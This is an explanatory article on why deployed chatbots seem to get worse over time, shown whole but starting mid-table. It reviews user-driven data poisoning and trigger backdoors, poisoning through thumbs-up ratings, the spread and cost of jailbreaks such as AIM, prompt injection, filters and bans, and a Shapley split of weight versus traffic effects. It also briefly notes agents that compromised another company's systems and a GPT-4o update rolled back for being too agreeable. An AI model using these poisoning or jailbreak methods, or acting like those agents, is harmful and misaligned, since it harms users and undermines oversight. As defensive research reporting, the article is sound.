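| None | 22.0% / 60.5% | 18.7% / 56.8% |
| Filter training data | 0% / 5.9% | 8.0% / 36.7% |
| Filter training data and replies | 0% / 5.4% | 1.7% / 18.2% |
| Label toxic examples | 0.1% / 6.6% | 7.3% / 33.5% |

Filtering worked well against an attacker who made no attempt to hide, but the filter had an unrealistic advantage because its training data contained much the same kind of language as the attacker used. A filter trained only on insults caught 70% of the planted abuse for DD-BART, down from 97%, and 60% for BlenderBot, down from 96%. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, caught only 17% at its recommended setting, so the researchers had to make it stricter.

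Rewording the abuse weakened the attack slightly when there was no defence, but it made the filters much less effective. Filtering the training data cut the success rate of the backdoor in DD-BART to almost nothing with an ordinary attacker, but only to 47% with an adaptive attacker who reworded the abuse. In BlenderBot, however, the adaptive attacker's backdoor succeeded less than 3% of the time, because few of the reworded messages got past the filter.

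Weeks and colleagues treat Tay as a real case of an indiscriminate attack, though the public evidence does not establish that it was one. Their experiments show that such an attack is possible, but only if malicious users account for a large share of the conversations. The researchers also ignored who sent each message. A real operator can see that the same account has been abusive forty times in a row, and Meta tried to use this kind of information.

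### What Meta learned from BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 to collect conversations for retraining, and planned from the start for users who would try to corrupt it. In early figures from Shuster and colleagues, users of the largest version rated only about 7% of its messages, liking 4% and disliking about 3%. Crowdworkers whom Meta paid to check ratings of a smaller version agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

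Users' messages were ruder than the bot's. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all user messages. Users flagged only 0.16% of the largest bot's messages as rude. Different people judged the two sets of messages, but the gap is so wide that a bot that simply imitated its users would almost certainly have become ruder.

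Rude messages also came disproportionately from the same people, which gave Meta's researchers a way to find them. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that learns from users' labels of messages as safe or unsafe. Each training set had about 200 messages from roughly 20 users, and half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often the resulting classifier was wrong, not how toxic a chatbot becomes. The errors still matter for chatbots because operators use such classifiers as filters, and trolls who can corrupt a filter may not need to fool it.

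The classifier was wrong 4% of the time with only honest users and 31% of the time with the trolls included. To find bad labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels of the rest and looked for disagreements. Removing individual messages on this basis cut the error to 19%. Also removing every message from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often cut it to 12%, not far from the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of the bad labels. The method also discarded many correctly labelled examples, since only 54% of those it removed were mislabelled.

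It failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who send only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe. Ordinary training gave an error of 21%, and the method that had worked best elsewhere raised the error to 28%. No method beat ordinary training. This is a problem for chatbots, because people don't label their messages in a normal conversation, and a bot that imitates them treats everything they write as a good example. Looking at a user's other messages did help to identify trolls in a set of 527 messages from the real BlenderBot 3. But the researchers used an existing safety classifier for this, so we learn little from this test about trolls whose messages look safe to such a classifier.

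Meta retrained the bot and published the result in 2023 as BlenderBot 3x. By then Xu and colleagues had more than 227,000 conversations, and about a quarter counted as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. That share is not far below the 30% that Weeks and colleagues poisoned in the experiments above, although Xu and colleagues report no organised attack. The adversarial conversations were much milder than the simulated ones, however. Crowdworkers found only 23% of the human messages in them inappropriate, while Weeks and colleagues' simulated attackers were abusive at every turn.

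The researchers first trained a small version of the bot on the raw data, and adding all the human messages lowered the estimated share of good replies from 83% to 79%. Training on the bot's own messages worked much better, with a separate model to sort good replies from bad. They trained this model on some 23,000 crowdworker judgements and cleaned-up user ratings. For the full-sized bot, they also discarded the approved examples from any user who had sent something unsafe. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%, and the share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

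BlenderBot 3x is good evidence that a company can improve a bot by training it on conversations with the public, even when many of those people are trolls. This took a lot of paid labelling, and the crowdworkers judged replies only in conversations that looked safe. Training the small version on rated replies improved its quality score but not its safety, and its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64% to 60%. The share rose above 99% only after Meta added examples of how to respond to unsafe messages and when to be less cautious.

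### How few examples are enough?

An attacker who needs 30% of all conversations will struggle against a service with millions of users. More recent work suggests that for some purposes the number of poisoned samples matters much more than their share. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data. In a collection of a million documents, 250 would be 0.025%.

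Suppose the bot in the worked example has two tendencies, one for ordinary messages and one for messages with the trigger, and each message updates only the tendency it concerns. After 250 hostile messages with the trigger, the second tendency is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 0.92. A million polite messages without the trigger would not reduce it. A real network does not separate the two so neatly, but there too, clean data dilutes a backdoor only if the data contradicts what the backdoor has taught the model.

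The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the model, the training method and what the attacker wants the model to do, so 250 won't always be enough. In the backdoor experiment by Weeks and colleagues, poisoning 1% of conversations amounted to roughly 240 abusive examples among 60,000, and the trigger worked less than 8% of the time. Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 examples to plant a backdoor in one small model and a few thousand in another. They also cite a 2023 experiment on human ratings in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked whatever the request.

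Users can also corrupt a model through their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a user who can only write prompts and rate replies with a thumbs up or down. The attacker gets the model to sometimes produce a false statement, and gives a thumbs up whenever it does. Because the company trains on replies that users liked, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement to everyone. The researchers simulated this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were malicious.

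In multiple-choice questions, the model went from choosing false claims about an invented animal 5% of the time to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%, and it was still 73% with only 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these cases, so an operator who relied on such tests would not have noticed the problem.

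But the model was much less likely to produce the false answer on its own than to pick it from two options. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the model answered as it had before the attack, even with 2,000 malicious examples. With 5,000, half of the training data, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. A second training method had much weaker effects, with false answers in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. The attack worked best on computer code. After 200 malicious examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, the people most at risk are programmers who accept code without checking it.

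An attacker's ratings might carry a lot of weight when a model has received few others. When Meta first reported on BlenderBot 3, its largest version had received about 640 ratings on 9,200 messages, so another 200 from an attacker would have been nearly a quarter of the total. A popular assistant collects far more ratings, but if an attack's success depends on the number of malicious ratings rather than their share of the total, popularity offers less protection than one would expect.

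### When clean data makes things worse

Clarke and colleagues found a case in which honest users could make an attack stronger. In one experiment, they took 600 requests for the name of a bird, put the name Michael in front of each, and paired them with bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. A model trained on these examples alone answered general questions from a user called Michael like a person of the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 similar requests from James and Alice, paired with current bird names. After training on both sets, the model answered Michael this way 72% of the time, and rarely did so for anyone else.

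The likely reason is that the 600 examples are ambiguous. Each contains both a question about birds and the name Michael, so the model can associate the old-fashioned answers with either. It mostly associates them with birds, and doesn't give them in conversations about something else. In the clean examples, other people ask about birds and get modern answers, which leaves the name Michael as the explanation for the old-fashioned ones.

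Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for L, the strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger appears in an unrelated conversation:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

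An experiment with the same quantities measured how often a model answered in German, and the rate rose from 0% to 72%. The examples contained no German. They were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to speak German. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match does not test the formula. They did check whether the extra training time was responsible by training for just as long on the poisoned data alone, and the model still never answered in German.

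So far this is a laboratory result in small models, mostly using a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Nobody has shown it in a chatbot that learns from the public. Other experiments have found that clean data weakens poisoning or makes no difference, and in most of the new experiments general instruction data had little or no effect. Still, an attacker would not have to create the right conditions in a public chatbot, because thousands of other people send it similar requests without the trigger.

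### Can filtering solve the problem?

An operator who retrains periodically has time to remove bad data before training, which is largely enough to stop attacks that rely on abuse. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that works even with a poor filter. The team, which includes several of the researchers who broke the filters in 2023, tested it on three models. The largest was Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

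With 30% of its training examples poisoned, Llama 2 gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic messages, against 9% after training on clean data. Filtering alone reduced this to between 28% and 38%, depending on the filter. The full defence replaces each reply that the filter catches with a polite one, then trains the model to prefer the polite version. The model can generalise from these pairs to abuse that the filter missed. The full defence brought toxicity below the clean-data level in every setting but one, where it was 15%, but training took about twice as long. The paper also reports that the defence holds up against attackers who try to evade it.

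Even without a defence, the models in these experiments almost never gave toxic replies to ordinary messages. DD-BART did so far more often in the 2023 experiments, probably because attackers had inserted abuse into ordinary conversations. Here, the planted abuse came from separate collections of mostly hostile exchanges, so the model could learn to be abusive only in reply to hostile messages.

Filters do worse when the harm isn't in the wording. Cheruvu and colleagues also planted replies that agreed with a toxic statement, expressed a prejudice or ignored signs that someone might hurt themselves. Perspective caught 84% of the replies that agreed with a toxic statement but only 20% of those that ignored signs of self-harm. Filtering with it reduced Llama 2's rate of toxic replies only from 60% to 52%. False financial news and insecure code would be harder still to catch because toxicity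 filters aren't designed to detect them. The same is true of obsolete bird names, which are neither toxic nor false.

Even if a filter removes nearly all malicious messages, an attacker may still succeed by sending more of them. If an attack needs 500 examples and the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker has to send 50,000. That many messages from a few accounts should be easy to notice, which is a good reason to judge users as well as messages. The messages would be much harder to find if they were spread over thousands of accounts, and none of these experiments tested a defence against that.

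The operator's last chance to catch poisoning before release is to test the new checkpoint. Tests should catch a bot that has become generally abusive, like DD-BART with 30% of its conversations poisoned. They are much less likely to catch a backdoor, since the tester would have to include the trigger without knowing what it is. With its most effective backdoor, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to fewer than 1% of ordinary messages. If someone discovers the trigger after release, the operator can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but must first work out which one came before the poisoning.

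## How can a frozen model behave worse over time?

Poisoning works only if somebody trains the model on the poisoned data. An attack doesn't change a model with frozen weights and no memory between sessions, so every new conversation starts from the same point. But some users look for inputs that make the model fail and share the ones that work, which others then reuse. These weaknesses existed at release, and by the tenth month far more people know about them.

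### One person searches, everyone copies

Suppose a chatbot fails once in 100,000 ordinary messages. Somebody then finds a jailbreak that works half the time, and it spreads until it appears in 0.1% of messages. Out of every 100,000 messages, the 100 with the jailbreak now produce 50 failures and the rest produce about one, so the observed failure rate rises to about 51 in 100,000.

Finding a jailbreak may take many attempts, but once one person finds it, everyone else can copy it. If one in 10,000 prompts that people invent is a working jailbreak, someone who tries 100 has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a thousand people who try 100 each will find about ten between them. Ordinary failures don't spread by copying, because most people who get a bad reply by accident don't want to get it again.

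*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into an exploit, which gets past the model's safety training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. A general-purpose exploit, which works with many payloads, is easier to share than one that works for only one request, because people with different aims can use it.

### Three measures of failure

People who say that a model has become less safe may have any of three quantities in mind. The failure rate on ordinary use is an average over a fixed sample of normal messages. The failure rate on current traffic is H(t), the average over whatever people are sending now. The worst known failure, W(t), is the highest chance of harm that anyone has found for a single input:

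$$W(t) = \max_{x \in S_t} h(x;\theta)$$

Here S_t is the set of inputs that people have tried by time t. This set never shrinks, so W cannot fall while the weights and safeguards stay the same.

The table continues the example, assuming that before release testers had found an input that worked 2% of the time, and that the jailbreak later falls to 0.01% of traffic as people lose interest.

| | At release | The jailbreak spreads | People lose interest |
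|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failure rate on current traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 51 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Worst known failure | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The model's worst failure over all possible inputs was fixed at release, and W, the worst failure found so far, gradually rises towards it as people search. Nobody can try every input, so nobody knows how much further W could rise. Published estimates of W can fall, however, because someone whose jailbreak works on two of its first three attempts may well overestimate how often it works.

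W also measures only how often an attack works, while the attack's danger depends partly on circumstances outside the model. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It takes into account how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can get it. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for availability, and one that is already public gets the maximum score. A jailbreak can therefore become more severe when somebody posts it online, even if the model hasn't changed.

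The same behaviour can also become less severe over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour gets the lowest rating.

### Unmodified chatbots meet 4chan

*Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), an early study, measured how much a chatbot's behaviour depends on its audience. The researchers tested two publicly available chatbots without changing their weights. One was a small version of BlenderBot with about 90 million weights. The other, TwitterBot, had more than 700 million, and its developers had fine-tuned it on tweets. The researchers sent them comments from four Reddit forums and from /pol/, the 4chan board whose users targeted Tay, then used Google's Perspective to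 rate the toxicity of both the comments and the replies.

| Source of the comments | Toxic replies, BlenderBot | Toxic replies, TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, /pol/ | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Reddit, politics | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Reddit, world news | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Reddit, funny | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Reddit, movies | 1.0% | 1.9% |

BlenderBot gave toxic replies nearly nine times as often to /pol/ users as to people discussing films. If /pol/ users had replaced the film fans overnight, anyone counting toxic replies might easily have concluded that the bot was learning from 4chan. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, since Perspective makes mistakes and might be more likely to flag replies about race or religion. The study also covered only single exchanges, so the figures leave out anything users could achieve by persisting over a long conversation.

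Most of BlenderBot's toxic replies to /pol/ followed comments that Perspective had not rated as toxic. A filter that blocked only comments rated toxic would have let these comments through. Si and colleagues then trained a separate language model on such harmless-looking comments to write more of them. TwitterBot gave toxic replies to 23% of the new messages, compared with about 4% of the harmless-looking comments from /pol/. BlenderBot's rate fell from about 7% to 2.7%, so the new messages were not always better at provoking toxic replies than comments not written for that purpose.

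The new messages also worked on three chatbots that had not been used in the search. These chatbots gave toxic replies 3% to 8% of the time, and 4% to 11% after the researchers refined the method. An attacker can therefore search for messages on one model and use them on another, whose operator will see nothing unusual until the attack begins.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The first widely shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT and similar models spread between online communities over weeks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts appeared on a single Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. After September, websites began to package jailbreaks and models together as a service, and people increasingly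 used the communities to promote these services.

Some people on Discord asked others not to post jailbreak prompts on public platforms, where developers might notice them. Jailbreaks that started on Discord also took longer to reach other sites. Sharing a jailbreak widely produces more failures, but it also lets developers see what to fix, so a jailbreak may last longer if it is kept secret.

Piet and colleagues measured how this affects a frozen model. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. They used these votes to estimate how popular each prompt was on a given day. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and froze it. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its weights had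 not changed, and a prompt that counted as a jailbreak in February still counted as one in December.

This is good evidence of input-driven drift, though in a filter, not a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of how common jailbreaks are, because the researchers chose the proportion of jailbreaks in the collection, about a sixth of the messages. They would have preferred real traffic from companies such as OpenAI, but privacy restrictions ruled that out. Votes on a website are a rough substitute, since someone who votes for a prompt once may use it a hundred times or never.

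### How hard is it to find a jailbreak now?

More recent figures mostly measure how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, not how many people use one. By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they had examined.

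The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the earlier one to help reliably with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. The safeguards had clearly improved, but the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new jailbreak. The first attack was fast partly because other attackers had already done much of the work and shared what they found.

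Protection is also uneven within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any safer. In the institute's analysis of data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers do on safeguards.

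An outsider would probably need longer than the institute's experts, who sometimes have special access. OpenAI, for instance, gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let them read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections during testing. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. But the public includes many more people than the institute's team, and they can keep trying after the institute's limited testing time ends.

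*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a single jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their components, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They estimated that an attacker with the same software would need $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

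These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Only the person who finds a jailbreak pays for the search, so a $14,000 jailbreak shared with a thousand people works out to $14 each. A high price therefore protects a model mainly until someone finds a jailbreak, and after that the developer has to block it before it spreads.

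FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is also weak evidence of what a different search would find. According to security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks before release, which may be one reason FAR.AI found none. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

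None of these tests followed one unchanged system for months. They compare different models, so they show that jailbreaks exist and that the effort needed to find them varies enormously, but they don't measure how quickly the public finds them after a release. The results from the frozen detector of 2023 measure decline more directly.

### Who gets hurt

In the example with 51 failures, 50 go to people who used the jailbreak. Everyone else still has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply. Unlike poisoning, a jailbreak normally affects only the session in which someone uses it.

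The output of that session can still harm other people. Tay posted its replies on Twitter, where anyone could read them. A private reply can do more damage if it helps the attacker commit fraud or write malware. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it designed its cyber safeguards with three disasters in mind: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a software attack that spreads by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. The victims of all three would probably be people who had never used the model.

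An agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs, can carry out the harmful step itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents working on a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A jailbreak did not cause the incident, but a jailbroken agent with similar abilities and access could do the same kind of damage. Someone other than the user can also attack through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the user may be the one harmed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

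### Filters and bans

Developers can respond to a known jailbreak before the next model is ready by adding a filter or banning the people who use it. Either step changes the service as a whole, even though the weights stay the same. A filter lowers the chance that a given input produces harm, while a ban removes some of the harmful inputs from the traffic. In the example, a filter that stopped 99% of jailbreak messages would cut the failure rate from 51 to about 1.5 in 100,000. If people then reworded the jailbreak so that the filter caught only half of them, the rate would rise to 26. Adding a filter can also lower the worst known failure, which can never fall while the weights and safeguards are both fixed.

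Piet and colleagues argue for a separate filter because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. The safety training of a model in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, but its operator can update a small detector every week. When they retrained theirs weekly, using its own predictions as labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks instead of 4%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages. This works as long as jailbreaks change gradually. A completely new kind can get past the detector, which then wrongly learns to treat it as harmless. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, but attackers could poison a filter that trains on public traffic.

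Jailbreaks may make up only 0.1% of traffic. At that rate, even a filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly stop about 100 out of 100,000 messages, along with the roughly 100 it correctly stopped.

Ordinary users lost access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. The US government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and considered the bypass minor.

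Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and replies, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the service became slightly worse even for programmers who had never heard of the jailbreak. The weights of Fable 5 itself presumably did not change between June and July, given Anthropic's policy on model names. The company says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it aims to find the serious ones before criminals do.

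Bans matter most for attacks that need many steps. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the company argues, the effort required would rise exponentially. This depends on whether the attacker can retry after a refusal. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and each jailbreak attempt works half the time. If one refusal ends the attack, the chance of completing all 20 steps is about one in a million. If the attacker can retry each refused step, the whole attack takes an average of 40 tries. Bans move the odds closer to one in a million if the attacker can't easily open another account. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, so two people may get different answers to the same question on the same day.

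A new release lets the developer build defences against known jailbreaks into the weights. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those are OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders began looking for new jailbreaks when Astra came out.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have far fewer options. They can't ban anyone who has a copy, and users can switch off any filters that come with it. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch weaknesses in copies it doesn't control. A developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one, along with every jailbreak found for it.

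## How can the two kinds of drift be told apart?

Suppose a chatbot failed on 1% of messages in March and on 10% in June. In between, its developer released new weights and a jailbreak spread among its users. If the developer kept both checkpoints and a record of each month's traffic, an investigator can work out how much each change contributed.

### Four tests

The most useful test is to run the same prompts on both checkpoints. The investigator samples complete contexts, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation, runs them on the March and June weights with the same settings, and counts the failures. Because the inputs and settings are the same, any difference too large to be chance must come from the weights.

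An investigator can measure how much answers vary by chance by running the same version twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. On a set of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the change. Rare failures need bigger samples. An investigator needs about 770 prompts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%.

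An investigator can also open fresh sessions, with no history or stored notes, and chat politely. If the chatbot is rude in these sessions much more often than it was in March, the cause must be something that all users share, such as the weights or the developer's instructions. Normal replies are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a poisoned model may misbehave only when its trigger appears, and some faults appear only in old sessions.

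Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a fault like this in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company wanted to save users money by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Anyone who investigated in a fresh session would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

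The quickest check is to compare the hashes of the two weight files. A hash is a short code that a standard program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one weight does. If the hashes match, the weights are the same and no update-driven drift has occurred. If they differ, the change may still be unimportant, since even one harmless training step produces a new hash.

The developer can still be at fault when the hashes match. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton responding to complaints about Claude 3 in 2024. Clinton said that the model files were exactly the same as at launch and that Anthropic saw nowhere "where drift could happen". In 2025 some users did get worse replies from Claude, and Anthropic blamed infrastructure bugs alone. One bug, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour,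 according to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

Finally, the developer can restore the earlier version and see whether the problem goes away. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company withdrew an update to its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In late April it had reversed an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the traffic changes at the same time, for instance because trolls lose interest. Sending a random half of users to each version on the same days is safer, because both then receive the same kind of traffic.

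Nobody outside Microsoft can run these tests on Tay, because the company has not released the records.

### Dividing the rise between weights and traffic

In the example, the investigator replays each month's traffic on each month's weights and gets four failure rates:

| | March traffic | June traffic |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | 1% | 4% |
| June weights | 3% | 10% |

The total rise is 9 percentage points. If the investigator changes the weights first, the rate goes from 1% to 3%, and the new traffic then takes it to 10%. This order assigns 2 points to the weights and 7 to the traffic. If the traffic changes first, the rate goes from 1% to 4%, and the new weights then take it to 10%. Now the traffic gets 3 points and the weights get 6. Averaging over the two orders gives

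$$\text{weights}=\frac{(3-1)+(10-4)}{2}=4 \qquad \text{traffic}=\frac{(4-1)+(10-3)}{2}=5$$

The order matters because the two changes interact. On their own, the new weights add 2 points and the new traffic adds 3, so if the effects just added up, the June rate would be 6%. The other 4 points appear only when both change, perhaps because the new weights are more vulnerable to the jailbreak that spread in the meantime. Whichever change comes last is credited with all 4, while averaging the two orders credits each change with 2.

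Splitting the interaction equally is a convention known as the Shapley value. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a drop in a model's performance among several changes in the data, and it works equally well when one of the changes is to the weights. With a third possible cause, such as new instructions from the developer, the investigator needs eight failure rates and must average over the six orders in which the changes could be made. *ShapShift* (2026) mentions a related method that separates changes in the inputs from changes in the right answer to a given input.

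The four rates are more useful than the averages for deciding what to repair. Restoring the March weights would lower the June rate by 6 points, to 4%, and blocking the new traffic would lower it by 7 points, to 3%. These improvements add up to more than the original 9-point rise because either repair also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

Chen and colleagues measured a real set of four rates. They gave GPT-4 100 questions that it was not supposed to answer, first plainly and then inside AIM, at the time the most popular jailbreak on the website JailbreakChat. AIM asks the model to play an unfiltered, amoral chatbot. The researchers read every reply and counted the direct answers:

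| | Plain question | Question inside AIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |

If everyone had asked plainly in March and used the AIM jailbreak in June, the share of questions GPT-4 answered would have risen from 21% to 31%, and people would probably have concluded that OpenAI had made it less safe. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be applied attributes +41.5 points to the jailbreak and −31.5 to the new version, which was much safer with both kinds of question.

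### GPT-4's apparent decline

A developer can also change the model behind a product while keeping the product's name. If the weights change, this counts as update-driven drift, even though users didn't cause it.

By July 2023 many people were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues seemed to prove it. GPT-4 had correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test had included only primes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that both versions usually guessed without doing the arithmetic. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite".

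Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's abilities from its behaviour in response to a given prompt. A model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out an ability or suppress it. They therefore expected the behaviour of a model like GPT-4 to vary a great deal while its abilities stayed much the same.

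Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, so it got about half of them right. But a program that looked only at the last digit would also have scored about 84%, matching the March version. The researchers drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases by excluding every composite with a factor below 30.

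Still, the June version had largely stopped following an instruction that used to help it. The researchers had asked both versions to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%. A second arithmetic task, counting "happy numbers" in a range, showed the same pattern. With the request, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, but without it accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%.

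The results for code depended on how the researchers graded the answers. The share that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed these marks, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the prime-number test showed changed behaviour, not lost ability, though they conceded that this is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI openly offered as different. Their study is therefore not evidence that users had changed the model.

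### How developers announce changes now

Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be a bigger story than the supposed decline. OpenAI now publishes dated release notes, which list, for example, two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 that didn't change the model's name. Some notes are vague. In August 2024, the company announced a new GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but said it was still working out how to describe the differences.

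Users may also hear about a change weeks after it happens. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, and accidentally reduced it at a third. The company explained this in a note on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake. Less thinking time can make answers worse without any change to the weights.

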